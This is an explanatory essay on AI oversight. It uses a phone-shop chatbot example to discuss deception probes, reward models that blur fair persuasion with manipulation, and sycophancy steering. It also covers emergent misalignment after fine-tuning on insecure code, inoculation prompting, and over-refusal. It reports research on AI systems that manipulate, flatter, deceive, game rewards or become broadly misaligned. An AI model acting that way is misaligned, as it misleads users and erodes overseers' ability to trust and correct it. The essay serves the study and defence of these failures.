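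If the detector raises an alarm, the chance of a lie rises from 10 percent to 0.031/(0.031 + 0.009), or about 78 percent, which is a good reason to investigate. If it stays silent, the chance falls only to about 7 percent, so silence gives the auditor very little support for claiming that the chatbot is honest.

Adding guesses also damages the weak hope. A model may be unsure about its own habits, so its denial can be a guess. Cooney and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B about four habits it had never been trained to have, and it falsely confessed to them in 17.5 to 20 percent of its answers. Two newer Qwen models did so in at most 2.5 percent of theirs.

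Suppose the phone shop's chatbot is equally uncertain, and the auditor's detector responds to that uncertainty by flagging 20 percent of the denials that aren't lies. An alarm now raises the chance of a lie from 10 percent to only about 15 percent. The detector still catches as many lies as before, but each alarm gives the auditor much less reason to act.

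## What a reward model does with cases it cannot tell apart

A reward model's scores change how the chatbot behaves, while a monitor that can't tell lies from guesses only wastes the overseer's time on false alarms. Suppose the phone shop trains a reward model that has a single category, "influence", for both persuasion and manipulation. The model still has to score every reply in that category.

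### Why the score is an average

Let *r* be the value that a careful overseer would give a reply, and *C* the reply's category. A reward model that can use only *C* gives every reply in a category the same score, *s*. Its average squared error within a category has two parts:

*E*[(*r* − *s*)²|*C*] = Var(*r*|*C*) + (*E*[*r*|*C*] − *s*)²

The first part is the spread of true values inside the category, which doesn't depend on the score. The second part is zero when *s* = *E*[*r*|*C*], so the best possible score is the average value of the replies in the category. More labelled examples make the estimate of that average more accurate, but they don't reduce the spread.

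Suppose a neutral reply is worth 0, fair persuasion is worth +1 and manipulation is worth −4. If 90 percent of influencing replies are fair and 10 percent are manipulative, an influencing reply is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−4) = 0.5 on average. That is more than a neutral reply is worth, so training makes the chatbot use both fair persuasion and manipulation more often.

If 30 percent of influencing replies are manipulative, the category scores 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5. Training then suppresses influence, so the chatbot stops making customers feel guilty but also stops comparing battery lives. The score changes sign at 20 percent. Every label in this example is correct, so the error comes entirely from the category.

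### Carrying a goal into coarser categories

The same kind of average appears in an older problem. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, asked what should happen to an AI's goal when the AI replaces its model of the world. The goal is a function *U* that gives a value to each state in the old model. De Blanc constructs a map, *φ*, that turns each new state *n* into a set of probabilities over the old states *o*. The value of the new state is then

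*U*′(*n*) = Σ *φ*(*o*|*n*) *U*(*o*)

In the paper's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. The map matches each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and splits the new middle position about equally between the two old middle ones. The right-hand end keeps its value of 1 and every other position gets 0, as most people would expect.

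The new model in that example is finer than the old one. If it is coarser instead, one new state, "influence", corresponds to two old states with different values. With weights of 0.9 for fair persuasion and 0.1 for manipulation, the formula gives 0.5, the same as the reward model's score.

However, the two results match only if the weights match. De Blanc gets the weights by choosing *φ* so that each model can simulate the other as accurately as possible, not from how often each kind of reply occurs. If that produced equal weights, influence would be worth −1.5.

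### Why comparisons give a different answer

Developers often ask people which of two replies is better, rather than asking them to score each one. They then fit a *Bradley–Terry model*, which predicts that reply *a* beats reply *b* with probability 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−(*s*<sub>a</sub> − *s*<sub>b</sub>)</sup>), where *s*<sub>a</sub> and *s*<sub>b</sub> are the replies' scores. If a fair reply and a manipulative one are in the same category, their scores are equal and the prediction is 50 percent, no matter how many times people preferred the fair one.

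Comparisons between categories don't produce the average value either. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects people's judgements but isn't an input to the reward model. It proves that when there is hidden context, a Bradley–Terry model ranks options by their *Borda count*, the average probability that an option wins a comparison. A distinction that the reward model can't represent has the same effect as hidden context.

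A comparison records which reply was better but not by how much, so a reply worth −4 loses to a neutral one just as a reply worth −0.1 does. If people always choose the better reply, the two methods score influence as follows, with neutral replies at 0.

| Share of influence that is manipulative | Average value | Comparisons won against neutral replies | Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 90% | 2.20 |
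| 30% | −0.5 | 70% | 0.85 |
| 60% | −2.0 | 40% | −0.41 |

When between 20 and 50 percent of influence is manipulative, a reward model trained on comparisons promotes influence even though influence does more harm than good on average.

Siththaranjan and colleagues found a similar problem in a real dataset, in which people had judged some pairs of replies by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness judgements scored the harmful answer above a harmless one 3.7 percent of the time, compared with 25.1 percent for a model trained on both kinds. The combined data didn't record which standard each person had used, so the labels are the more likely cause here.

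The researchers also trained reward models to predict a range of possible scores for each reply. Using the bottom of the range instead of the middle cut one model's preference for harmful answers from 32.1 to 13.4 percent. The same method would score influence in the phone shop close to −4, which would discourage fair persuasion as well as manipulation.

### When training changes the mix

The average is accurate only for the mix of replies in the labelled data. If nothing else in the reward separates fair persuasion from manipulation, training increases both in the same proportion. The split stays at 90–10, so 0.5 is still the correct average.

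Now suppose the phone shop adds customer ratings to the reward, and manipulation gets 0.2 more in approval than fair persuasion. Fair replies score 0.5 and manipulative ones score 0.7, so a chatbot trained to maximize this reward ends up using only manipulation, whose true value is −4.

Developers usually add a penalty for departing from the chatbot's original behaviour. The odds of manipulation over fair persuasion start at 1 to 9. If the penalty has strength *β*, training that reaches its optimum multiplies those odds by *e*<sup>0.2/*β*</sup>.

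| Penalty strength | Share of influence that is manipulative | Average reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 0.52 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 45% | 0.59 | −1.3 |
| 0.05 | 86% | 0.67 | −3.3 |
| 0.01 | Almost 100% | 0.70 | −4.0 |

The reward rises as the true value falls, so a developer who watched only the reward would think training was going well. A tiny advantage has a large effect because the reward model gives no opposing signal within the category.

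Labelling a new batch of replies would reveal the problem, but the reward model still couldn't tell fair persuasion from manipulation. If 86 percent of influence were manipulative, the updated reward model would score all influence at −3.3, and the next round of training would suppress fair persuasion too.

### Users whose approval is easy to win

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 language models on the approval of simulated users. Half the users were "gameable", meaning they rewarded harmful advice if it was what they wanted to hear. The other half rewarded roughly what was good for them. In one example, an aspiring fashion model who asks about smoking to stay thin gets an enthusiastic yes, while a cautious new parent gets advice about healthier ways to manage stress.

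Larger models showed a smaller difference in harmful behaviour between the two kinds of user when acting as therapists (a correlation of −0.84 with size), but a bigger difference when giving general advice (0.81) or discussing politics (0.72).

The therapy prompts stated a gameable user's vulnerability outright, while in the other two settings the models had to infer it from how the user wrote. Eshuijs and colleagues identified this difference as one reason for the reversal, and the role that the prompt gave the model as another. If a model distinguishes between users more finely than its reward does, it can use those distinctions to find the users who reward bad advice.

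The trained models treated the two kinds of user differently, so a coarse representation in those models is an unlikely cause. The problem was the reward, because the language model that simulated the users had instructions to predict their satisfaction. Bad advice that pleased a user could therefore get the same score as good advice, whatever the simulating model represented internally.

### Subtle errors

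Factual errors are easier to study than manipulation because researchers can check the labels. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models prefer a correct answer to a similar one with a mistake in it. For general questions, they prompted GPT-4o to insert a factual error into its own answer, and people checked that the error was there. For maths and code, they sampled many answers from GPT-4o and paired a correct one with an incorrect one.

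In one example, a reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct answer describing Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition, and 4.47 to the same answer with "superposition" changed to "entanglement". In a Bradley–Terry model, that gap gives the correct answer a 50.2 percent chance of being preferred, almost the same as the 50 percent it would have if both answers fell into a single category. A longer version of the wrong answer scored 4.66.

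In the benchmark's "Hard" comparisons, the wrong answer has the stylistic advantage of being longer or better formatted. The reward model with the best overall score in 2024 was right on 46.6 percent of them, less than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

Scores have since improved a great deal. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 76.1 percent across the whole benchmark for a model that lists the differences between two answers before choosing. The model scored 92.4 percent on safety but only 63.2 percent on code. The paper's comparison leaves out a stronger model from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which scored 96.0 percent overall and 93.5 percent on the Hard comparisons.

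An earlier Skywork reward model, built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, scored 49.3 percent on Hard. For the newer model, the developers mainly changed the training data, using people and language models to check or correct millions of comparisons. Adding 12 million unchecked comparisons in an earlier trial had produced no gain, so quantity alone doesn't explain the improvement, and bad labels are the likelier cause of the older model's failures. The new training also changed the model's activations, so the older version may well have lacked some distinctions that the newer one learned from better labels.

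Accuracy also depends on the underlying model. Trained on the same 26 million checked comparisons, reward models built on Qwen3 scored 54.8 percent on Hard with 0.6 billion parameters and 70.1 percent with 8 billion. The 8-billion-parameter Llama version scored 86.5 percent. Better labels helped the smallest model much less, which suggests that its representation limited its accuracy.

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) raised a reward model's accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard subset from 42.4 to 56.6 percent without collecting new comparisons. They estimated how each training comparison affected the model's errors on the benchmark, gave some comparisons more weight and others less, reversed the labels of about 5 percent, and retrained the model. Overall accuracy stayed about the same because the model did worse when style favoured the correct answer.

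The gains varied by subject. On general questions, Hard accuracy rose from 29.9 to 65.9 percent, so the model could learn to put content ahead of style once the training data favoured style less. On code, it rose only from 29.1 to 29.4 percent. Even when the right and wrong programs had the same style, the model chose correctly just 53 percent of the time. A coarse representation is a more plausible explanation for code than for general questions, although the training data may have contained too few useful comparisons of code.

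General-purpose models can also miss small errors when they act as judges. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) tests them on formal mathematical proofs. When a wrong proof contained only a minimal change, Claude Opus 4.5 was right 52 percent of the time and GPT-5.2 40 percent. Newer models have replaced both. The two judges may have lacked the relevant distinction or just failed to check each step, and the scores alone don't show which.

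### Agreement and admitted doubt

In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five reward models, including some of the best available, for several known biases. One test used only questions for which the reward model scored the right answer highest. They then added a message in which the user suggested an answer, and measured how often the reward model favoured agreeing with the user.

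| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong user | Agreed with a right user |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, favoured agreement about equally often whether the user was right or wrong, as a model with one category for agreement would. It was also no better than chance on maths questions, so it may have been unable to identify many of the correct answers. The other four distinguished right users from wrong ones but still rewarded agreement too much. For them, bad labels are the more likely cause, since people who grade replies may prefer ones that agree with them.

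Fein and colleagues tried to correct the bias by removing a direction for agreement from the activations. They couldn't reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other problems. The value of agreeing depends on whether the user is right, but removing the direction affects both cases.

All five reward models preferred a confident wrong answer to the same answer with "I'm not entirely sure" in front of it. A reward model with this bias would teach the phone shop's chatbot to state its guesses as facts.

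Removing a direction for expressions of doubt reduced the bias. The reward models then tended to prefer doubtful wording on questions they had got wrong and direct wording on those they had got right. Their activations must already have contained some information about which answers were reliable. A general preference for confidence had outweighed that information, which again suggests that the bias came from the labels.

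### Harmless requests that sound harmful

*Over-refusal* means declining a safe request because it resembles a dangerous one. A reward model could cause this if it puts all alarming requests in one category and averages over them. If most of those requests in the training data are harmful, refusing will score best even when someone only wants to know how to kill an enemy in a video game.

The results from Wang and colleagues suggest that their reward model didn't group harmful requests with harmless but alarming ones. Before they reweighted its training data, it scored an answer higher than a refusal for 92.2 percent of the harmless but alarming requests, when both replies had the same style. For harmful requests, it scored the refusal higher 98.6 percent of the time. A model that treated all of these requests alike would do badly on one set or the other.

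Reweighting the comparisons damaged this ability. When the correct answer was also the longer or better-formatted reply, accuracy on the harmless requests fell from 96.3 to 52.2 percent. A full answer is usually longer than a refusal, so reducing the preference for length also raised the scores of refusals relative to full answers. The researchers traced much of the drop to a small class of training comparisons in which people had rejected a short refusal. The balance of the training data is therefore a more likely cause than an inability to tell the requests apart.

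Chatbots show a similar pattern. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) examined a small Llama 3.1 model that sometimes refused harmless tasks involving alarming text, such as translating a question about making chlorine gas. The model's activations during these mistaken refusals were close to those for ordinary requests of the same type, such as other translations, rather than to those for harmful requests.

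A probe separated the mistaken refusals from the correct ones almost perfectly, starting at the first layer. But the two sets of prompts came from different sources and used different words, so the probe may have detected only the wording. Steering the model is a more informative test. Removing a single direction for refusal cut the model's refusal of harmful requests from 68 to 20 percent, but affected mistaken refusals less. Using a separate direction for each task eliminated the mistaken refusals and preserved more of the correct ones.

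The model therefore seems to have enough information to treat the two cases differently. Maskey and colleagues didn't examine how the model learned to refuse, but training examples that link alarming words to refusal are a more likely cause than a coarse representation.

### Distinctions that shouldn't affect the score

Reward models can also make distinctions that are too fine, giving different scores to answers that are equally correct. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang et al., 2026) tested several reward models on answers to a request to name a 2019 Wimbledon winner. Six of the answers were correct, because the tournament has singles and doubles events. One reward model gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3. Farah's score was lower than the −18.8 it gave Jack Sock, who didn't win anything that year.

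The paper separates two abilities that ordinary accuracy tests tend to mix up.

- **Discriminative ability:** how often the better of two replies gets the higher score.
- **Specificity:** how often two equally good replies get the same score, within a small tolerance.

A reward model can rank every good reply above every bad one and still be poor at giving equally good replies the same score. Suppose good replies score 1 and bad ones score 0, except that irrelevant details move each score up or down by less than 0.5. Every good reply still scores higher than every bad one, but two equally good replies almost never get the same score. On a set of questions with several correct answers, the reward model that gave the Wimbledon scores had a discriminative ability of 99.2 percent and a specificity of 42.4 percent.

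Viswanathan and colleagues propose deliberately making the scores coarser. They score each reply several times with small random parts of the network switched off to measure how much the score varies. They then group replies whose scores are too close to separate reliably, and give each group one score. This raised the same model's specificity to 52.5 percent and lowered its discriminative ability only slightly, to 97.4 percent.

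In one training experiment, 80 percent of a reward model's training comparisons favoured responses that followed instructions, and 20 percent favoured responses that used words such as "possibly". A language model trained on the raw scores learned to use these words so heavily that it followed instructions less well. Grouping the scores reduced this decline.

With four existing reward models, grouping improved 10 of 24 results by more than one standard deviation and made none significantly worse. But each result is an average of only three runs, and in one case a failed run lowered the average maths score from 51.6 to 33.4 percent.

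Under the squared-error formula, giving several replies one score adds an error equal to the variance of their true values, so merging is safe when those values are the same. The variance is zero for six equally correct answers. It is 2.25 for the phone shop's influencing replies, 90 percent of which are worth +1 and 10 percent −4.

Grouping could still help the phone shop by treating any difference in reward below 0.3 as a tie. Manipulation would then lose its advantage of 0.2, and training would no longer favour it over fair persuasion. But real differences below 0.3 would disappear too, and manipulation would still earn the same positive reward as fair persuasion.

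## How correcting one behaviour changes others in the same category

A reward that averages over a coarse category gives the chatbot the wrong signal, but even a correct signal can change the model's behaviour in cases that nobody meant to correct. Suppose the phone shop's chatbot agrees with customers who wrongly believe that a phone is waterproof. The shop trains it to agree less, and it starts contradicting customers who are right.

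### Why a correction spreads

Steering adds a vector *v* to a model's activations. Suppose, as a simplification, that the chatbot's tendency to agree with customers who are wrong depends on how far its activations lie along one direction, *s*, and its tendency to agree with customers who are right depends on how far they lie along another, *g*. If both directions have length 1, steering changes the first tendency by *v*·*s* and the second by *v*·*g*, the projections of *v* onto the two directions.

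Let *s* = (1, 0) be the direction for sycophantic agreement and *g* the direction for genuine agreement. Steering with (−1, 0) lowers sycophantic agreement by 1, and its effect on genuine agreement depends on the angle between *s* and *g*.

| Relation between the two directions | *g* | Change in genuine agreement | A vector that lowers only sycophantic agreement by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | (1, 0) | −1 | None |
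| Overlapping | (0.8, 0.6) | −0.8 | (−1, 1.33) |
| At right angles | (0, 1) | 0 | (−1, 0) |

In the first row, the chatbot has a single category for agreement, so no steering vector can change one kind of agreement without changing the other. In the second row, the obvious vector has a large side effect, but a better vector exists.

Even in the third row, where the chatbot keeps sycophantic and genuine agreement completely separate, the shop can pick a vector that lowers both. The usual method is to average the activations for replies that agree, do the same for replies that disagree, and subtract the first average from the second. If half of the agreeing replies are sycophantic and half are genuine, their average is (0.5, 0.5). With the disagreeing replies at (0, 0), the resulting vector is (−0.5, −0.5), which lowers both kinds of agreement by 0.5.

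Training a model to score one case lower also lowers its scores for cases with similar activations. If the model's score is a weighted sum of its activations, a training step that lowers the score of a case with activations *x* changes the weights by −*ηx*, where *η* is the step size. The score of any other case, with activations *y*, then changes by −*η*(*x*·*y*). If a sycophantic reply has activations (1, 0) and a genuine one has (0.8, 0.6), a step that lowers the sycophantic reply's score lowers the genuine reply's score 80 percent as much.

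Unlike a fixed steering vector, training can undo its own side effects if the data also includes examples where the customer is right. Those examples push the score for genuine agreement back up, and over many steps the weights can move towards the better solution in the second row.

### One vector, two kinds of agreement

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, looked for this side effect in Llama 3 8B. A user stated an opinion and asked the model, in the role of a friend, whether it agreed. For each of 25 topics, the user took opposite sides in separate conversations, such as saying that cats are better than dogs in one and the reverse in another. A model that agrees with both sides is probably being sycophantic, while one that agrees with only one side may just have a preference. For example, the model agreed 90 percent of the time that books are better than movies but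 usually rejected the reverse.

Buchan made the steering vector by subtracting averages, as in the example above. Before steering, the model agreed 93 percent of the time on the sycophantic topics and 96 percent of the time with true statements, such as "the Earth is round." Steering cut sycophantic agreement by 89 percent and agreement with the true statements by 14 percent. A test that measured only sycophancy would have missed the drop in agreement with true statements.

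The activations for the two kinds of agreement occupied largely different sets of directions. Their similarity was about 0.15, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles, compared with 0.32 when Buchan split the same activations at random. Yet the steering vector's projections onto the two sets were nearly equal, with a ratio between 0.90 and 0.97. Buchan concludes that the model distinguishes the two kinds of agreement but that this vector can't target either one alone.

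It is still unclear why equal projections had such unequal effects. Buchan suggests that the difference arises later, while the model writes its reply, or in individual attention heads. A simpler possibility is that the model was much more confident about the facts. Buchan argues that the similar starting rates rule this out, but rates near 100 percent can hide large differences in confidence. With 20 trials per statement, a 99.9 percent chance of agreeing is hard to distinguish from a 98 percent chance. If steering divided the odds of agreeing by 120, a 93 percent chance would fall to 10 percent, while a 99.9 percent chance would fall only to 89 percent.

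Another possible explanation for the difference in directions is that the activations differed by subject rather than by kind of agreement. The sycophantic topics were nearly all matters of taste, such as tea versus coffee, while the true statements were about science and history.

Buchan found that the side effect was larger with a neutral prompt than with the friendly one. At half the steering strength, agreement with true statements fell from 100 to 70 percent with the neutral prompt, compared with a drop of 3 percent with the friendly prompt.

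### Separate labels, separate directions

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, kept the topic constant. In one dataset, a user claims that 18 − 12 is 5 or 6, and the model agrees or disagrees, with or without flattery such as "You are brilliant." The researchers used only questions that the model answered correctly when nobody suggested an answer. They computed separate directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise.

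In the early layers of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. The direction for praise was nearly at right angles to both throughout.

Steering along the direction for sycophantic agreement changed the rate of that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over layers. The more affected of the other two behaviours changed by only 1.0 point. In Llama 3.1 8B, which is closely related to Buchan's model, the figures were 7.1 and 0.6 points.

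Buchan pooled all agreement into one vector and added it at layer 8, where the model may have barely begun to separate the two kinds of agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues labelled the two kinds separately, and in the larger Qwen model the selective effects began only around layer 20. If the two kinds start out merged, that would also fit the suspicion that the differences Buchan saw at layer 8 came from the subjects.

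Together, the studies suggest that an intervention can change several behaviours at once even when the model represents them separately. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that earlier researchers could steer "sycophancy" as if it were one behaviour because a vector made from mixed examples overlaps with every behaviour in the mix. An intervention on sycophancy may also affect lying, because some of the attention heads that Pandey linked to sycophancy were also active in instructed lying.

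It is less certain that the phone shop could repair its chatbot this way. In the main experiments, the model almost never agreed with wrong users, so the researchers used steering to increase sycophancy rather than reduce it. They did this without disturbing genuine agreement, but that doesn't prove they could remove sycophancy with as little effect on it. On a harder set of questions, where about half of the model's answers agreed with misinformation, steering changed sycophantic agreement 4.5 times as much as the most affected other behaviour.

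### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow behaviour can change how it behaves in unrelated situations. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) cites two figures to show how much the rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions. A model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6 percent on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

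Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code with prompts that requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. The broad misbehaviour largely disappeared, so the code alone can't explain the spread. But this reduction doesn't always appear. In Nadaf's fine-tunes of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, those trained on the ordinary insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time.

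In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) examined how the effects of fine-tuning spread from the training prompts to unrelated questions. They fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on insecure code or risky financial advice and measured how the activations for each prompt shifted. They then reconstructed the shifts for the unrelated questions from the 128 main directions of the shifts for the training prompts. The reconstructed and actual shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9.

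The two shifts were more alike for questions whose activations had overlapped more with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning. In a middle layer, this overlap explained 84 percent of the variation in similarity, compared with 3 percent for overlap with random directions. In the last layer, it explained only 26 percent. This is roughly what the product *x*·*y* predicts, but the researchers didn't run the same analysis on models fine-tuned on harmless data, so some of the similarity could be a general effect of fine-tuning unrelated to harm.

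The broad damage was also hard to separate from learning the narrow task. Zhang and colleagues trained one model on the bad financial advice with many learning schedules. Runs that learned the advice better tended to be less aligned on 320 questions about harm (a correlation of 0.84). When one run learned the advice at least as well as another, it never scored more than about 2 points higher out of 100 on those questions.

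### One broad category, or something else

The most popular explanation is that the model represents the bad code as part of a broad category, something like "what a malicious character would do", and training strengthens the whole category. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) supports this explanation with evidence from a sparse autoencoder. One of the autoencoder's features, labelled "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model examined. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

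Nadaf's experiments suggest that such a category exists before the fine-tuning. He gave the original model the same replies with two different prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. The differences in activations between the two were similar across four unrelated subjects. When he removed the directions of these differences throughout fine-tuning, the rate of broad misalignment fell from 27.7 percent to zero. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5 percent.

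But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, and its score for this narrow behaviour fell from 0.90 to 0. Nadaf measured the narrow and broad behaviours with the same alignment ratings, so this result isn't independent of the broad one. It is still consistent with the idea that the two behaviours share one category, and that removing the category removes both.

Emergent misalignment doesn't depend on a model forgetting its earlier safety training, though forgetting may contribute. Further training might weaken that safety training, so that the model reverts to what it learned from raw text. If forgetting were the only cause, the fine-tuned model should misbehave on the same questions as the version that never had safety training. Zhang and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the two models' misbehaviour, averaging about 0.3 or less. Wang and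 colleagues also produced emergent misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence against a single category in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They scored each change from 0 (none) to 1 (the worst possible result). Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on Betley's eight questions, the typical pair differed by 0.28 on at least one kind of misbehaviour, four times what measurement noise would produce. If every dataset strengthened the same category, the models should have misbehaved in more similar ways.

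However, the rate on those eight questions correlated with the average change across all eight kinds of misbehaviour, at 0.84. A shared component may therefore determine much of how badly a model misbehaves, while the dataset influences the form the misbehaviour takes. The average change ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The Qwen result may be weak evidence about that model's categories, because the fine-tuning method left much of the model's unusual architecture unchanged.

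Coarse categories could also result from harmful training rather than explain its effects. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had models answer a questionnaire about morality while playing 100 different characters. GPT-4o chose one of the two extreme ratings for 19 percent of its answers before fine-tuning and 73 percent after training on insecure code, so its portrayals had become more black and white. Training on secure code also raised the figure, to 48 percent, so more than half of the increase may come from fine-tuning on code of any kind. On a personality questionnaire, insecure code raised the share from 30 to 60 percent, while secure code lowered it slightly, to 27 percent.

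The broad-category reading therefore seems partly right. Harmful fine-tuning uses directions that many kinds of bad behaviour share, and some of these directions exist before the fine-tuning. But models also respond to differences between datasets, and the control with educational prompts suggests they can treat the same code differently depending on why someone asked for it.

### Changing the prompt during training

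If the spread depends on how the model interprets the bad examples, developers might limit it by changing that interpretation. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out when people use the model. In a simple test, they trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish replies written in capital letters. When the training prompts said "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

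The same method reduced emergent misalignment. When the training prompts included the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", models trained on three datasets still learned the narrow behaviour but were much less misaligned in general than without it. One dataset contained only odd tastes in art and music, so the method helped even when the examples weren't harmful.

Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by making the bad examples less surprising. As in the cat example, training pushes less on what a model already predicts well. If an instruction raises the probability of a word from 1 to 90 percent, the push towards that word shrinks by about 90 percent, leaving less pressure to change the model's behaviour everywhere. An instruction with similar wording that didn't mention the bad behaviour had no such benefit, which fits this explanation.

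The behaviour can come back, however, when prompts resemble the training data. In *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 trained on the educational version of the insecure code seemed almost perfectly aligned on ordinary questions, but gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class. Models inoculated with the "malicious, evil" instruction misbehaved even when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which had no such effect on the original model.

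Inoculation worked better when the model learned from examples it had written itself. In one test, when the inoculation prompt was present, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6 percent of the time after training on its own wrong answers to trivia questions, compared with 21.6 percent after training on another model's answers.

Diluting the bad data can hide the problem in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent ordinary assistant replies. The model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time on the standard questions, but 22.3 percent of the time when the prompt asked for the answer as Python text. Wang and colleagues reported that a few hundred harmless examples could reverse emergent misalignment, but a test without cues like the Python format could miss any misalignment that remained.

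A prompt can bring the behaviour back even if it differs in meaning from the inoculation prompt. In one experiment, even an instruction to do the opposite sometimes did so. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts were most likely to do this when they produced activations similar to those during training. This similarity predicted the behaviour's return better than similarity of wording did. The result is only a correlation, from two sizes of one model family, but it suggests that the model's own categories determine where the behaviour reappears. An overseer who chose test prompts by their wording could therefore miss prompts that bring the behaviour back.

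In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) reduced this leakage by not inoculating some of the training examples. In their main tests, 5 percent of the examples showed the wanted behaviour without the unwanted one. The researchers gave these clean examples varied, ordinary prompts, repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training, and inoculated the rest. Across six combinations of model and behaviour, this reduced the unwanted behaviour more than inoculating everything did, and on average it preserved more of the wanted behaviour.

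The phone shop could use this method on sales transcripts that mix good product advice with guilt trips, but someone would first have to pick out the transcripts free of manipulation. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues deliberately put bad examples among the clean ones, leakage rose substantially. Inoculating some clean examples by mistake did little harm, so the shop should treat doubtful transcripts as manipulative.

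## What overseers can do when the distinction is missing

The phone shop's overseer wants to separate lies from guesses, but her probe doesn't distinguish them. If the activations contain the difference in a form the probe can't detect, she needs a better probe. If the chatbot never learned the difference, she has to teach it. If the difference depends on facts the chatbot doesn't have, she has to find them elsewhere. Trying a better probe first makes sense because it leaves the chatbot unchanged.

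### Build a better probe

Researchers train many deception probes on instruction pairs. They give a model the same true statement twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to deceive, and the probe learns to tell the two apart. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* replaced the general instruction to deceive with instructions for 16 specific kinds of deception, such as bluffing, evasion and concealment. It tested the resulting probes on a small Gemma model, using ten datasets.

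| Probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| General instruction | 0.689 |
| Best single probe for all ten datasets | 0.721 |
| Best targeted probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

The last figure is an upper limit, because the researchers chose each probe after seeing how it scored. When they chose the best-scoring probe on one half of a dataset, it also scored best on the other half 45 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent by chance.

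*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* also includes a fairer test, on new examples of each kind of deception. The probe targeted at a given kind beat the general probe in 12 of 16 cases but was among the best three in only 8. The targeted probes therefore probably detect some features that many kinds of deception share.

The largest gain, from 0.374 to 0.697, was on questions where a role gave the model a reason to lie. In one, the model played a Boeing spokesperson, and a customer asked whether the company had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The general probe flagged a truthful reply as deceptive, but a probe trained on overt lies did not.

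Even 0.697 is modest. Probes trained on labelled examples from the datasets themselves scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. These probes may have learned quirks of each dataset, but the result suggests that the training examples were a bigger problem than missing information.

The phone shop's overseer should therefore build each training pair from the two things she wants to separate, deception and guessing. Pairs that contrast honest and deceptive answers don't train a probe to recognize guesses. She could instead pair an instruction to contradict information the chatbot has with an instruction to guess when it lacks the information.

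The instructions can reveal the answer to the probe, though. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) applies its probe only to the reply, because the instruction contains the word "honest" or "deceptive". This helps, but the reply's activations still depend on the instruction.

A stronger protection is to add training examples in which the misleading cue suggests the wrong label. The successful probe built by von Klinski and colleagues used nearly the same training data as an earlier one, plus wrong answers that the model had been instructed to give. On role-played answers, the AUROC rose from 0.885 to 0.976. Such examples are easy to make, but only for cues that someone has thought of.

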